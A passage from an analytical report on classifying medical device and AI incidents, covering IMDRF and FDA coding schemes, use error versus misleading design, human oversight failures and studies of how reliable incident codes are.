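| No device problem | No identified device or use problem (A24), no apparent adverse event (A25) | Cause unrelated to the device (D10), problem not confirmed (D14) |

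The design code, D01, does not fit in a single row because its subcodes include both badly designed software and controls that are hard to operate. An analyst who counted only the general code would combine malfunctions with misleading interfaces, and would not know whether to recommend new software or a new interface.

The two codes for patients who ignored instructions, D1101 (failure to follow instructions) and D1108 (reasonably foreseeable misuse), are also hard to tell apart. In one of IMDRF's examples, a hip implant broke during intensive sport, which the manufacturer's instructions had ruled out, and the conclusion is coded D1101. In another, a plate in a patient's leg broke because the patient put too much weight on it against the surgeon's advice, and the conclusion is coded D1108. The distinction may be that D1101 concerns the manufacturer's instructions rather than a doctor's,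 but D1108 seems to fit the hip case too, since it is surely foreseeable that some people with new hips will play sport.

Competent performance has the weakest match among the device codes. The nearest is probably D12, for a known inherent risk. PMDA's version requires that the accompanying documents already list the adverse event and that the manufacturer has taken all reasonable measures to reduce the risk. A device could meet both conditions and still injure someone while working as it should. The second condition is useful because it stops manufacturers from excusing a harm just by warning about it.

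In IMDRF's example of D12, a patient's breast implants ruptured, and the patient also developed capsular contracture, in which scar tissue tightens around an implant. IMDRF attaches D12 to the contracture, which can happen around an intact implant. But the same report contains "Material Rupture" and a finding that a malfunction occurred. If a database stores the codes as separate lists, nobody can tell whether D12 explains the rupture or the contracture. IMDRF also doesn't say whether the maker had taken all reasonable measures.

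D12 would not suit the Crosetto fraud, because the callers meant to do harm. If a voice generator were a medical device, a coder might choose D1107, which covers deliberate damage or reckless misuse with a clear intention to cause harm. The coder could also add D0105, for inadequate or missing safety measures, since IMDRF allows several conclusions in one report. Neither code would record that the generator had produced a convincing voice, which someone deciding whether to restrict access would most want to know.

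Coders can use A24 for an adverse event with no identified device or use problem, but the code could cover many unrelated events. Emergo by UL warns that A24 and the other catch-all codes are too general for meaningful trend analysis. When no term fits, coders can use A27 or D17, "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available". IMDRF advises people who regularly need such codes to propose a new term, which can make gaps in the list visible.

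### A working defibrillator and a missed pneumonia

Example 3 in N86 is about an automated external defibrillator, which analyses a patient's heart rhythm and advises or delivers a shock only when the rhythm calls for one. A patient collapsed, somebody applied the defibrillator, and the patient died. The manufacturer reviewed the data and confirmed that the device had correctly classified every signal as not calling for a shock. A field representative then tested the device and found that it worked.

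Example 20 concerns AI software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays so that doctors review those images first. The software failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. Treatment came late and the patient needed intensive care. The investigation found that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had misclassified patterns common in COPD as normal variation.

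| Group | Defibrillator | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| A: device problem | No Apparent Adverse Event (A25) | False Negative Result (A090803) |
| G: component | Not applicable (G07001) | Computer Software (G02008) |
| E: signs and symptoms | None (E2403) | Pneumonia (E0733) |
| F: health impact | Death not related to reported adverse event (F29) | Misdiagnosis (F13), delayed diagnosis and treatment (F04, F05), worsening of disease (F07, F30) |
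| B: type of investigation | Event History Log Review (B24) | Event History Log Review (B24), analysis of information from the hospital (B15) |
| C: findings | Device Problem Excluded (C1902) | AI Training/Validation Problem Identified (C1010) |
| D: conclusion | Cause Not Established (D15) | Cause Traced to AI Training/Validation Process (D19) |

The defibrillator's codes record a patient's death without attributing it to the device. They also record that the manufacturer checked the device's data and ruled out a device problem. But they omit the field representative's test, which should have its own code under IMDRF's rule that reporters list every type of investigation. They also don't record that the device correctly withheld a shock.

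The conclusion code loses more information. D15 is also used in an example where an artificial lens became unstable in a patient's eye and nobody returned it to the manufacturer for examination. Counting conclusion codes would group this unchecked lens with the defibrillator, which passed its checks. The findings codes distinguish them, with C1902 for the defibrillator and C20, "No Findings Available", for the lens. A researcher who wants to know how often devices worked as intended therefore has to read the two fields together.

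IMDRF has long struggled with this distinction. CISMeF's *No Device Problem Found*, an entry in a French medical terminology catalogue, defines the older finding of that name as covering a device that "either functioned as intended or a problem was not found". These are very different results, because a faulty device can pass testing if, for example, the fault is intermittent and might not appear on the manufacturer's test bench.

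In March 2024, IMDRF added two conclusion codes to separate two investigation outcomes, according to Oracle's *IMDRF updates*. In PMDA's translation, D1401 meant that the investigation could not clearly establish whether the device had a problem, and D1402 meant that it had clearly established there was none. A draft of IMDRF's guide (2024) used D1402 for the defibrillator. IMDRF's release notes (2026) list both codes as retired and include two new findings, C1901 and C1902, among the additions.

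The change makes sense, because "the device had no problem" is a finding and doesn't explain why the patient died. But it makes comparisons over time risky. A case that a manufacturer would have coded as D1402 in 2025 may be coded as D15 in 2026, which would make "Cause Not Established" more common even if devices and investigations stayed the same. In N43, IMDRF did not expect the codes to change often, since each change forces companies and regulators to reprogram their systems. It now revises them every year, and accepted 128 of 380 requests for the 2026 release, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026).

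American manufacturers could not copy the defibrillator example exactly. The FDA reserves "No Apparent Adverse Event" for its own staff, because the code would mean that nobody had to report the event. A24 is probably the closest alternative for a manufacturer that has filed a report and then finds that its device was not at fault.

The X-ray case fits the scheme better, since the software clearly failed at its task. The codes identify the wrong result, the component and the origin of the error. They also separate a training problem (D19) from an error in the program's code (D18). Car engineers similarly distinguish a system that is inadequate for its task from one that is faulty, and the remedies differ here too. The X-ray software needs better training data and validation, and a programmer looking for a bug in its code might find none.

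The codes also omit other details that would matter for the remedy. No code identifies elderly patients with other illnesses as the group that the training data underrepresented. The codes also do not show that the problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions. The manufacturer could have added D0106, the code for a design change that it had not properly validated. Without it, an analyst might recommend more varied training data and overlook the need to repeat old tests after each update.

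The codes also leave out the hospital's part in the delay. The software was supposed to move suspicious images up the queue, so a doctor could still have found the pneumonia later despite its mistake. The patient's wait would depend on the length of the queue and how much staff relied on the flags. The example doesn't cover either, although a hospital could probably change both sooner than the manufacturer could retrain the model.

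"Pneumonia" is also a questionable entry. IMDRF tells coders not to record conditions that existed before the event, and it leaves out the defibrillator patient's collapse for this reason. The X-ray patient already had pneumonia when the software missed it. The health impact codes record that the illness got worse, but a researcher who saw only the symptom code might think the software's error had led to a new infection.

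Similar failures in AI and conventional devices can also receive different codes. In Example 8, a laboratory test missed an infection because its developers had not allowed for every known variant of the pathogen. The observed problem is again "False Negative Result", and the cause is again something the developers failed to cover, but the conclusion is D01, device design, rather than D19. Anyone comparing design failures in AI and conventional devices would have to combine the two codes, or AI would appear to have fewer design failures than it does.

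A reader can recover much of this from the narrative, the free text that accompanies the codes. IMDRF deliberately keeps the conclusion codes broad and notes that regulators may ask for more detail in the narrative. This helps someone studying one report, but not someone counting codes across thousands. N86 also has no example of AI that did its task well and caused harm. Only one of its 20 examples, the X-ray case, is about AI, and it describes a failure.

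### Death, injury and malfunction

The FDA also gives each report an event type, mainly death, serious injury or malfunction. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or requires medical or surgical intervention to prevent such damage. The event type is separate from the seven groups of codes and records different information.

The three types are easy to misread because death and injury describe what happened to a person, while malfunction describes what happened to the device. If a ventilator breaks and the patient dies, the report goes under death. The malfunction type therefore mostly covers failures that did not kill or seriously injure anyone, so using it to count all malfunctions would leave out the most harmful ones.

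Under US rules, a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if its device may have caused or contributed to it. The device need not have malfunctioned, because the rules also count poor design, labelling and user error as ways a device can contribute. If nobody died or was seriously injured, the manufacturer must report only when the device malfunctioned and the same malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but may choose whether to report malfunctions.

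The rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include claims on the label, or otherwise to perform as intended. A device therefore malfunctions if it fails either the specification test or the intended-purpose test.

If a radiologist had noticed the missed pneumonia within minutes and the patient had come to no harm, the manufacturer would still have to report the malfunction, because the same mistake could easily put another patient in intensive care. It would also have to report the error if it had been found in a test with no patient involved. The FDA code for the first case is 4582 (no clinical signs or symptoms), and the code for the second is 2645 (no patient involvement).

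Suppose instead that the software had flagged the X-ray correctly, a doctor had misread the flag, and a colleague had corrected the mistake in time. This is a use error with no malfunction and no serious injury, so the manufacturer would have no duty to report it, even if the same error could seriously injure the next patient. The manufacturer also wouldn't have to report a device that worked as intended but nearly injured someone.

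The law thus affects the mix of causes in the data before anyone assigns a code. Malfunctions are bound to be overrepresented among the reports without serious harm, so these reports are not evidence that near misses seldom result from use errors or competent performance. A reporting rule for AI with the same conditions would have a similar gap. It would cover a medical chatbot's dangerous advice that a doctor caught in time, but not a perfect voice clone that failed to fool its target.

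## Use error and misleading interfaces

Reporting rules leave out many near misses that begin with a user's mistake, but device regulators still expect manufacturers to prevent such mistakes. Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the main EU law on medical devices, requires manufacturers first to eliminate or reduce risks through safe design, then to add protections, such as alarms, against the remaining risks, and only then to rely on warnings and training. They must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk of use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features, which affect how people see, reach and handle it. If a pump's screen led nurses to enter 50 instead of 5.0, the manufacturer would have to consider changing the screen before relying on training.

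### Normal and abnormal use

The main international standard on use error is *Medical devices* (2020), usually known as IEC 62366-1. It comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. Without assigning blame, the standard defines a use error as a user's act or omission whose result differs from either what the manufacturer intended or what the user expected.

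The standard divides use into normal and abnormal. Normal use includes correct use and use errors, so a nurse who presses the wrong button on a pump is still using it normally. Use is abnormal only if the user deliberately does or omits something, this violates normal use, and the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the user interface. The IEC gives reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information as examples. Manufacturers who follow the standard assess and reduce the risks of normal use, but not those of abnormal use.

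The third condition is odd because it classifies a person's conduct partly by what the manufacturer could have done about it. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, writes that the reason for including it "remains a secret of the standards committees". A plausible reason is to stop manufacturers from dismissing violations that a better design would have prevented. But it also leaves a gap, because some violations that a manufacturer could have controlled fit neither category, according to Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating*. The Crosetto fraud might be one of these if the voice generator's provider could have stopped it by asking for proof of the minister's consent.

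The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines use error more narrowly. The user's action must differ from what the manufacturer expected, and the result must be one that the user did not expect and that did or could harm someone. Device failure can contribute to the result but cannot be its only cause.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Johner Institute gives the example of a patient who shares a lancet, a small blade for drawing blood, with relatives even though the instructions say it is for single use. The institute also argues that an action becomes reasonably foreseeable once it has happened. If that is right, manufacturers can no longer call a kind of misuse unforeseeable once it has been recorded in an incident database.

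### Which use errors count as incidents

EU law uses some of these distinctions to define an incident, which is a malfunction of a device or a deterioration in its characteristics or performance, including use error due to ergonomic features. The definition also covers inadequate information from the manufacturer and any undesirable side-effect. Side-effects are the closest the definition comes to harm from competent performance, because they can occur when a device works exactly as designed.

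Casus Consulting, summarising EU reporting guidance, writes that use errors generally aren't incidents unless the device's ergonomic features caused them. Manufacturers should still document other use errors, and abnormal use, in their quality management systems.

A manufacturer therefore has to decide why the user made a mistake before it knows whether it has an incident. In Great Britain, by contrast, a manufacturer must report a use error that meets the usual reporting criteria, and consider the design as part of the report. For example, if a user wrongly assembles a ventilated patient's breathing circuit and pressure builds up, the report should discuss whether the design made the device hard to use safely and whether the instructions need improving. The British approach seems better for AI incidents too, because it creates a record before anyone has settled who was at fault.

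### Why engineers stopped saying "user error"

Engineers used to call these events "user errors". Newman (2019), a usability engineering manager, says that changing how manufacturers treat such errors is a fundamental part of human factors engineering, the discipline that fits products to people's abilities and limits. In its German-language guide, the Johner Institut explains that the aim is to reduce errors caused by poor usability, not to blame the user. The old term also discouraged investigation, because people had little reason to examine the interface once an event was recorded as "user error".

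The new term, "use error", doesn't guarantee a better investigation. In one report to the FDA, a manufacturer used it but still concluded that the device had nothing to do with the event, writing that its system and software "functioned as designed" and adding, "This was a use error related event."

### Five questions for an investigator

The FDA describes users as perceiving information from a device, interpreting it and then acting. To find out whether a design contributed to an error, an investigator can follow the same order and ask what the user perceived, believed and did. The investigator can then ask whether the design made the error more likely and whether other users made the same error. The examples in the table are hypothetical and come from the FDA.

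| Question | What went wrong | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user perceive? | An alarm's pitch was too high for some users to hear | Tones with several frequencies |
| What did the user believe? | Users entered a weight in pounds, unaware that the device recorded kilograms | More noticeable units |
| What did the user do? | A user tried to replace a battery but couldn't open the stiff compartment door | A door that needs less force |

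A bystander sees only the action, and the same action can have opposite explanations. In an example from the Johner Institute, a hospital technician disables a ventilator's alarms because they are distracting. In one of the FDA's examples, a user permanently turns off a device's alarms, thinking he has only paused them. "Staff switched off the alarm" would describe both events. The technician's act is abnormal use, while the other user needed clearer controls and a confirmation step.

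The best way to learn what someone perceived and believed is to ask, and the FDA recommends neutral questions such as "What happened? How did that happen?" The answers need checking against what people did, because users may not notice their own errors. Observers can also be wrong about a user's reasons. AI incident coders usually have neither an interview nor a recording of the screen, so they often have to leave the answers about perception and belief blank.

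The fourth question is whether a specific feature could lead a reasonable person to make the mistake. In another of the FDA's examples, a user setting up a dialysis machine connects the fresh and used fluid to the wrong ports. The two containers look alike, and all the connectors are identical. A manufacturer could print a warning, but different connectors would make the mistake impossible.

Asking whether other users made the same error helps distinguish a misleading design from an unusual user. In a hypothetical test of an infusion pump, three participants start flushing the tube while it is still attached to the patient. Two more don't make the error but say that the same screen confused them. The manufacturer changes the screen, and in the next test nobody makes the error or reports confusion. An investigator who counted only errors would have missed two of the five people the screen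 misled.

A small usability test can easily miss a problem. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If 5% of users would make a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. So the absence of an error in testing doesn't show that a user who later made it in an incident was unusually careless.

A common error does not prove that the design is at fault. The FDA describes a test in which several people skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a glucose meter. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but said "that's just not how I do it". The FDA concluded that further changes to the interface would probably not help. It still calls the omission a use error. But the omission was deliberate, went against the instructions and apparently could not be prevented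 by further interface design, so it would also count as abnormal use under the IEC's conditions.

### Use problems in reports on machine-learning devices

Four health informatics researchers in Australia compared use errors with other problems in devices that use machine learning. They searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on 508 devices from published lists, then checked which devices used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports.

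Two of the researchers independently classified each event and then agreed on a single main problem, based on the root cause the reporter gave or the most significant factor that led to the event. They divided the problems into device problems and use problems, and separately recorded whether a patient came to harm:

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
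| Device problems | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

Use problems made up only 7% of the events, but they were about four times as likely as other events to involve harm (10 of 18 compared with 33 of 248, a ratio of 4.2 with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7). Of the 223 events without harm, 175 were hazards that could have hurt someone, and 11 were near misses that users caught in time.

Eleven of the use problems were errors in operating a device, such as incorrect settings or a badly positioned patient. In one case, a user working from home on a small laptop screen accidentally moved the target of a patient's radiotherapy, and the person who approved the plan didn't notice. The other seven were contraindicated uses, in which someone used a device for a purpose or patient the manufacturer had ruled out.

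Most of the device problems had little to do with machine learning. In 203 events, the device failed to capture any data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as broken parts or unexpected movement. Errors in the algorithms were the main problem in only 25 events. One type of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events, so the 93% share for device problems mainly reflects faults in that machine.

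The relative risk of 4.2 probably overstates how much more dangerous use problems are in practice. US rules require reports of many harmless malfunctions but not of harmless use errors, so harmless use errors are more likely to be missing. If use problems had really caused harm at the same 13% rate as device problems, there would have been about 65 harmless ones alongside the 10 harmful ones, but MAUDE contained only eight. If only one in eight harmless use problems reached the database, and all the other events did, the reporting rules alone could account for the whole difference.

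The filed event types can't correct for this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions glucose-meter reports that were filed as malfunctions even though the problem was attributed to users. In the Australian researchers' sample, 10 of the 43 harmful events were use problems.

### A normal result during a heart attack

In five of the seven contraindicated uses, people having heart attacks used a consumer heart monitor, which reported a "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor could detect several irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, during which the rhythm can remain normal. According to its label, it was not intended to detect heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed the events to use error. One user with a completely blocked artery delayed seeking emergency care because "it said nothing was wrong".

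The five questions instead suggest that the result itself was a misleading interface, even though the label was accurate. These users read the screen correctly but took "normal" to mean that their hearts were healthy, an inference that someone with chest pain and no medical training could easily make. At least one then waited to seek care, while at least two others sought it anyway. The obvious change would be to state next to each result that the monitor cannot detect a heart attack.

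Classifying these five events as device problems would have reduced the number of use problems from 18 to 13 and raised the relative risk to about 5, because only one of the five counted as harm. The broad finding would still hold, but the manufacturer would need to respond differently.

A manufacturer can also improve a design without admitting that its device malfunctioned. One maker of radiotherapy planning software reported that its device had worked as designed but said it would consider usability improvements to prevent similar errors.

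### Drivers who stop watching

Partly automated cars depend on a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Hoffmann treats crashes in which the driver failed to do this as failures of human oversight, and notes that people are bad at passively monitoring a system for long periods. According to Hoffmann, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, calls this problem "automation complacency" and attributes it at least partly to manufacturers' design choices. The page Hoffmann cites for the term is from a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations.

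In a typical case, the driver may have seen no warning, believed the car was in control and looked away. Dozens of incidents in AIID involve cars of this kind, so these drivers were not unusual. NHTSA's investigation also found many crashes in which the system returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in a second, so a driver who was waiting for an alert had almost no chance of avoiding the crash.

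A late handover from car to driver doesn't establish that the car's design caused the driver's inattention. A driver who had been watching the road might have seen the hazard long before the car handed over control. Comparing how often drivers look away in cars that monitor attention in different ways would provide better evidence. If drivers looked away much less when a camera tracked their eyes, manufacturers of cars without such a camera would find it harder to blame the drivers.

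The same evidence would be relevant when drivers fool the steering-wheel sensor with a substitute hand, which ISO regards as abuse. Under the IEC's third condition, this would be abnormal use only if the manufacturer had no further reasonable means of preventing it, and a camera might be such a means.

Hoffmann also mentions driver-assistance crashes under a separate category, "AI failures". This is reasonable because Hoffmann allows an incident to have several mechanisms, and a crash can involve both a car that fails to recognise an obstacle and a driver who fails to notice.

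### Reviewers who cleared nobody

Human reviewers are also supposed to catch a machine's mistakes in office work. Hoffmann describes an English test that immigrants could take to meet the UK's language requirement. ETS, which ran the test, looked for people who had sat it for others by using voice recognition software to check whether the same voice appeared in several recordings. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a flagged test invalid only if two members of staff agreed. It declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest "questionable". The government cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

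A flag that appears on 97% of recordings carries almost no information about any one of them. By Bayes' rule:

P(cheated | flagged) = P(flagged | cheated) × P(cheated) / P(flagged) ≤ P(cheated) / 0.97

Even if the software caught every cheat, a flag could multiply the probability that a candidate had cheated by at most 1.03. A reviewer who thought that 20% of candidates had cheated should have put the probability for a flagged candidate at no more than 20.6%. Reviewers could reasonably have concluded that most flagged candidates had cheated only if they already had strong grounds to think that most candidates had.

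Hoffmann suggests two psychological explanations: automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is, and anchoring bias, the tendency to keep one's own judgement close to a machine's prediction. Both are plausible, but they don't settle how much of the responsibility lay with the reviewers, which depends partly on what they saw. If ETS showed them one flagged recording at a time and never told them the overall rate, they couldn't see the clearest sign that something was wrong, and "misleading interface" would be a fair label. If they knew the rate and carried on, the error was more clearly theirs or their managers'.

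Requiring two people to agree is a much weaker safeguard if both know that the software has flagged the recording. ETS could have tested the reviewers by mixing in unflagged recordings without telling them which were which. If the reviewers had rejected those much less often than flagged recordings of similar quality, ETS would have had good evidence that the flag was influencing them.

People sometimes follow a machine's advice because ignoring it could put them at risk. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should inform decisions rather than automate them. But many states require prescribers to consult the system before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely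 heavily on the scores, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medication. These doctors may already understand the score, in which case retraining them or redesigning the screen would do little. An investigator should also ask whether the user could safely have acted differently.

### Overreliance on a chatbot

A misleading interface is harder to separate from a faulty output in a chatbot, because the conversation is both the interface and the output. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 AI incidents involving children. One detailed example is a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with artificial characters. The paper records the main failure as "Overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design".

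This category combines a user's action with a company's. Readers can't tell from a count of such cases whether children relied too much on systems that presented themselves honestly, or whether the systems encouraged them to treat a program as a person. For this case, Jiao and colleagues recommend safety tests that cover whole conversations, oversight by guardians and mandatory escalation. The company would have to do most of that work, so the label "overreliance" does little to help choose a remedy and could be read as blaming the child.

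The evidence is also harder to gather than in a case with one wrong answer. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long interaction can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so an investigator might have to read months of conversation. In a sample of 150 incidents, their coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha. This measure corrects for chance much as kappa does, and 0.67 is by convention the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

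The Florida lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice raises a similar question about an adult. Even if the man relied on the chatbot, he may have ignored a clear warning, or the answers may have given him good reason to trust them. To find out, a coder would need to see what he asked, what ChatGPT replied and what else was on the screen.

### Is every use error a design fault?

For almost any mistake, one can imagine a design that would have prevented it. A glucose meter could stay locked until it detected disinfectant, and a car could slow down whenever its driver looked away. If every mistake that a different design could have prevented counted as a design fault, nearly every use error would be one. Coders would then almost always choose "misleading interface" over "use error", which would make the "use error" category nearly useless.

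Use error and misleading design don't have to be alternative categories. In the IEC's and FDA's definitions, a use error is an event, while a misleading design is one possible explanation for it. The IMDRF also has separate codes for observed problems and their causes. A report can therefore record both that a nurse entered the wrong dose and that the decimal point was almost invisible. Recording the use error would be useful even if every use error had a design cause, because it would direct investigators to how people use the device rather than to, say, its battery.

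"Design fault" still needs a limit, or it would cover every accident that a more cautious product might have prevented. A sensible limit is to require the investigator to name a change that was available at the time, would have made the error less likely, and would not have created a worse problem. The infusion pump's screen meets this standard, because the manufacturer changed it and the errors stopped without new ones appearing. The glucose meter that requires disinfectant might not meet it, because a broken sensor could prevent someone with diabetes from checking their blood sugar in an emergency.

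The condition about new problems matters most when the proposed change is another warning. In one of the FDA's examples, a user ignores a real overheating alarm because the device has given so many false ones. Similarly, if a chatbot attached a medical warning to every answer, people could soon stop reading the warnings.

Some use errors will have no good design remedy. The FDA acknowledges that making a device error-proof is practically impossible, and it accepts a remaining risk if reducing it further isn't practical and the benefits outweigh it. But what is practical changes over time, and an AI company, unlike the maker of a hip implant, can often change a product already in use. A coder should therefore record the date, the system version and the suspected design feature, and mark the feature's link to the error as untested unless somebody has tried changing the feature.

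## How reliable medical device codes are

MAUDE receives millions of reports, so people who want to know how often a screen misled someone, or how often a pump broke, usually have to search by code. Researchers have tested how reliable these codes are, mostly by checking them against each report's narrative. This catches codes that contradict the narrative but misses errors in the narrative itself. To find those errors, researchers have to compare the first account of an event with what an investigation later found. Few studies seem to do this for device faults and human errors, and the clearest example covers only 37 incidents.

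### Human or technical, before and after investigation

*Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) studied incidents from 2019 to 2021 that involved health IT, such as electronic patient records. Each report had a description by the person who reported the problem, and nearly all also had an account by the manufacturer that investigated it. Two researchers independently coded the contributing factor in each text as human or technical.

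The researchers agreed well with each other. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86 for the first descriptions and 0.85 for the manufacturers' accounts. But the same incident often received a different code after the investigation:

| First account | After: technical | After: human | After: both | After: too little information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 17 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 28 |
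| Human | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Too little information | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 37 |

Of the 32 incidents with a code at both stages, 15 (47%) changed code. Jabin and colleagues call this "over two-thirds", which doesn't match their table. Human-factor codes changed most often. All seven of the incidents first coded that way were recoded, six as technical and one as both.

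If we leave out the incident with both factors, the codes from the first account and the investigation matched in 17 of 31 cases. About 20 matches would be expected by chance, because technical codes were so common at both stages. Kappa is therefore about −0.28. There are too few incidents to show that first accounts are worse than guessing, but there is no evidence here that they are better.

The totals show very little of this, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Technical factors fell from 28 to 24, and human factors rose from 8 to 10.

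In one incident, a patient's summary went out with another person's information. The cause was a software error in how the system threaded messages, although it looked like a human mistake. In another, the system withheld information from a patient record by default to comply with data protection law, and staff thought the information was missing. The software worked as its designers intended, but staff may not have been able to tell from the screen that some information was hidden.

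The sample included only incidents that manufacturers had fully investigated, so it may not be typical. "Human factor" is also broader than use error. In three of the eight cases that moved from technical to human, the final problem was the system's configuration, which could be an IT department's mistake rather than a nurse's.

The later code isn't necessarily right either, since it relies on a company with an interest in the answer. But if the companies had mainly been shifting blame onto users, we would expect few codes to change in the other direction, and six did.

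### Deaths, injuries and malfunctions

Event types should be easier to get right, because the narrative often includes the fact that a patient died. The largest study to check this is *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021). Its often-cited figure of 23% is easy to misread.

The researchers used software to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggested a death, such as "patient expired". Reporters had filed 52% of the 290,141 matching reports as deaths. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 of the others. In 23% of the sample, the patient had died, according to the narrative.

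So 23% is not the share of deaths that reporters misfiled. The sample excluded every report that was already filed as a death, and the search had selected the others for words that suggested one. Scaled up, the result implies about 31,552 deaths under other labels, in addition to the 151,145 reports filed as deaths:

31,552 / (151,145 + 31,552) ≈ 17%

This 17% is the better estimate of how often deaths are mislabeled, though some of these labels may be correct. The FDA requires "death" when the device may have caused or contributed to the death, or when the cause is unknown, so a report doesn't qualify for that label if the patient clearly died of something else. The FDA similarly told MedTech Dive that an analysis has to consider the whole report, later supplements and the context in which words like "death" appear.

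The figure was somewhat higher for MitraClip, a device for leaking heart valves. Reporters had filed 97 of 392 deaths involving it as injuries or malfunctions, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

Reports of injuries can also have the wrong event type. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, examined 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 and found 160 that described injuries but had the event type "Malfunction" or "Other". Some of these codes may be correct, because the "Injury" event type covers only serious injuries.

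Even a correct injury label does not identify the cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a review of 50 injuries and deaths in robotic gynaecological surgery, which attributed 21% to operator error and 14% to technical failures. The other 65% were not directly related to the robot.

Babic and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction. Of the 943 reports they examined from 2010 to 2023 on devices with AI functions, only two had the event type "death", and both concerned users of a blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth. One user's wife reported his death, which later turned out to be unrelated to the monitor. The other user's husband told the company about her death, and the report mentioned her many health complications but contained no sign that the monitor was involved.

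Babic and colleagues consider both labels inaccurate. The first clearly is, but the second may be defensible, because the FDA asks for "death" to be selected when the cause of death is unknown.

They also object to an "injury" label on a report about HeartFlow Analysis, a heart test. A patient received a negative result, later had serious chest pain, and needed an urgent referral when a scan showed the result was wrong. HeartFlow blamed an analyst's mistake rather than its software. But US rules count user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so the label seems right. It would mislead only someone who took it as a judgement about the software. If the analyst's work was part of what HeartFlow sold, the mistake could also count as a product failure.

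### What "malfunction" covers

Reporters filed 91% of the 943 AI device reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports for other devices. The share is still 89% (310 of 349) without the two products that account for 594 of the AI device reports, the Dario monitor and a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes.

A better reason for caution is that the malfunction label covers very different events. Of the 275 reports on the Dario monitor, 231 were labelled malfunctions, and Babic and colleagues write that many of these were attributed to user error. One user got a false result after putting an expired cartridge of test strips in the meter. In another report, the user realised the mistake was his own, and the manufacturer concluded that "there was misuse of the device".

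Babic and colleagues don't say how many such reports they found, so nobody can use their paper to correct the 91%. If all 231 were user errors, which is very unlikely, the share of malfunctions would drop to 66%.

Most of the microbe reports describe a wrong identification, and many of these errors seem to come from gaps in the machine's library of known microbes. Every part of the machine may have worked, so car engineers would probably call this an insufficiency rather than a fault. Preventing these errors takes a larger library, because a repair would not add the missing microbes.

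### A language model recodes the reports

Li, He and colleagues (2026) checked event types on a larger scale in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the narratives of 1,841 reports on AI devices and the FDA's coding instructions, but not the manufacturers' codes. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in only 119 reports (6%).

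Four people then compared the two sets of codes for a sample of about 90 reports, without knowing which codes came from the model. Leaving out ties, they preferred the model's event type 88% of the time.

Li and colleagues drew the sample from reports where the model and the manufacturer disagreed, so the 88% does not mean that 88% of all manufacturers' event types were wrong. Half of the sampled disagreements were about the event type and half about the device problem, which is why 44 of the 90 event-type comparisons were ties. If the 88% held for all 119 disagreements, the manufacturer's event type would be the worse choice in about 105 of 1,841 reports, or just under 6%.

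That result also depends on the judge. In the 119 disagreements, GPT-4.1 chose its own answer over the manufacturer's 86% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from a different company, chose GPT-4.1's answer only 67% of the time. By Claude's judgments, the manufacturer's choice was worse in 80 reports, or about 4% of the total. Human judges agreed with each other on event types 81% of the time, but only 30 reports had two judges, and the 95% confidence interval is 64% to 98%.

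The true error rate could also be higher, because the model and the manufacturer can make the same mistake, which is especially likely with malfunctions. Li and colleagues defined "malfunction" for the model as a failure to meet specifications "and/or if neither Death nor Injury are applicable". The model could therefore use the label for an expired test strip without finding a fault in the meter.

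The same definition affected the death reports. The model gave a different label to five reports that manufacturers had filed as deaths. For three of them, all four judges preferred the model's label, "malfunction". Relabeling a death report this way can add a malfunction to the count even if the device worked.

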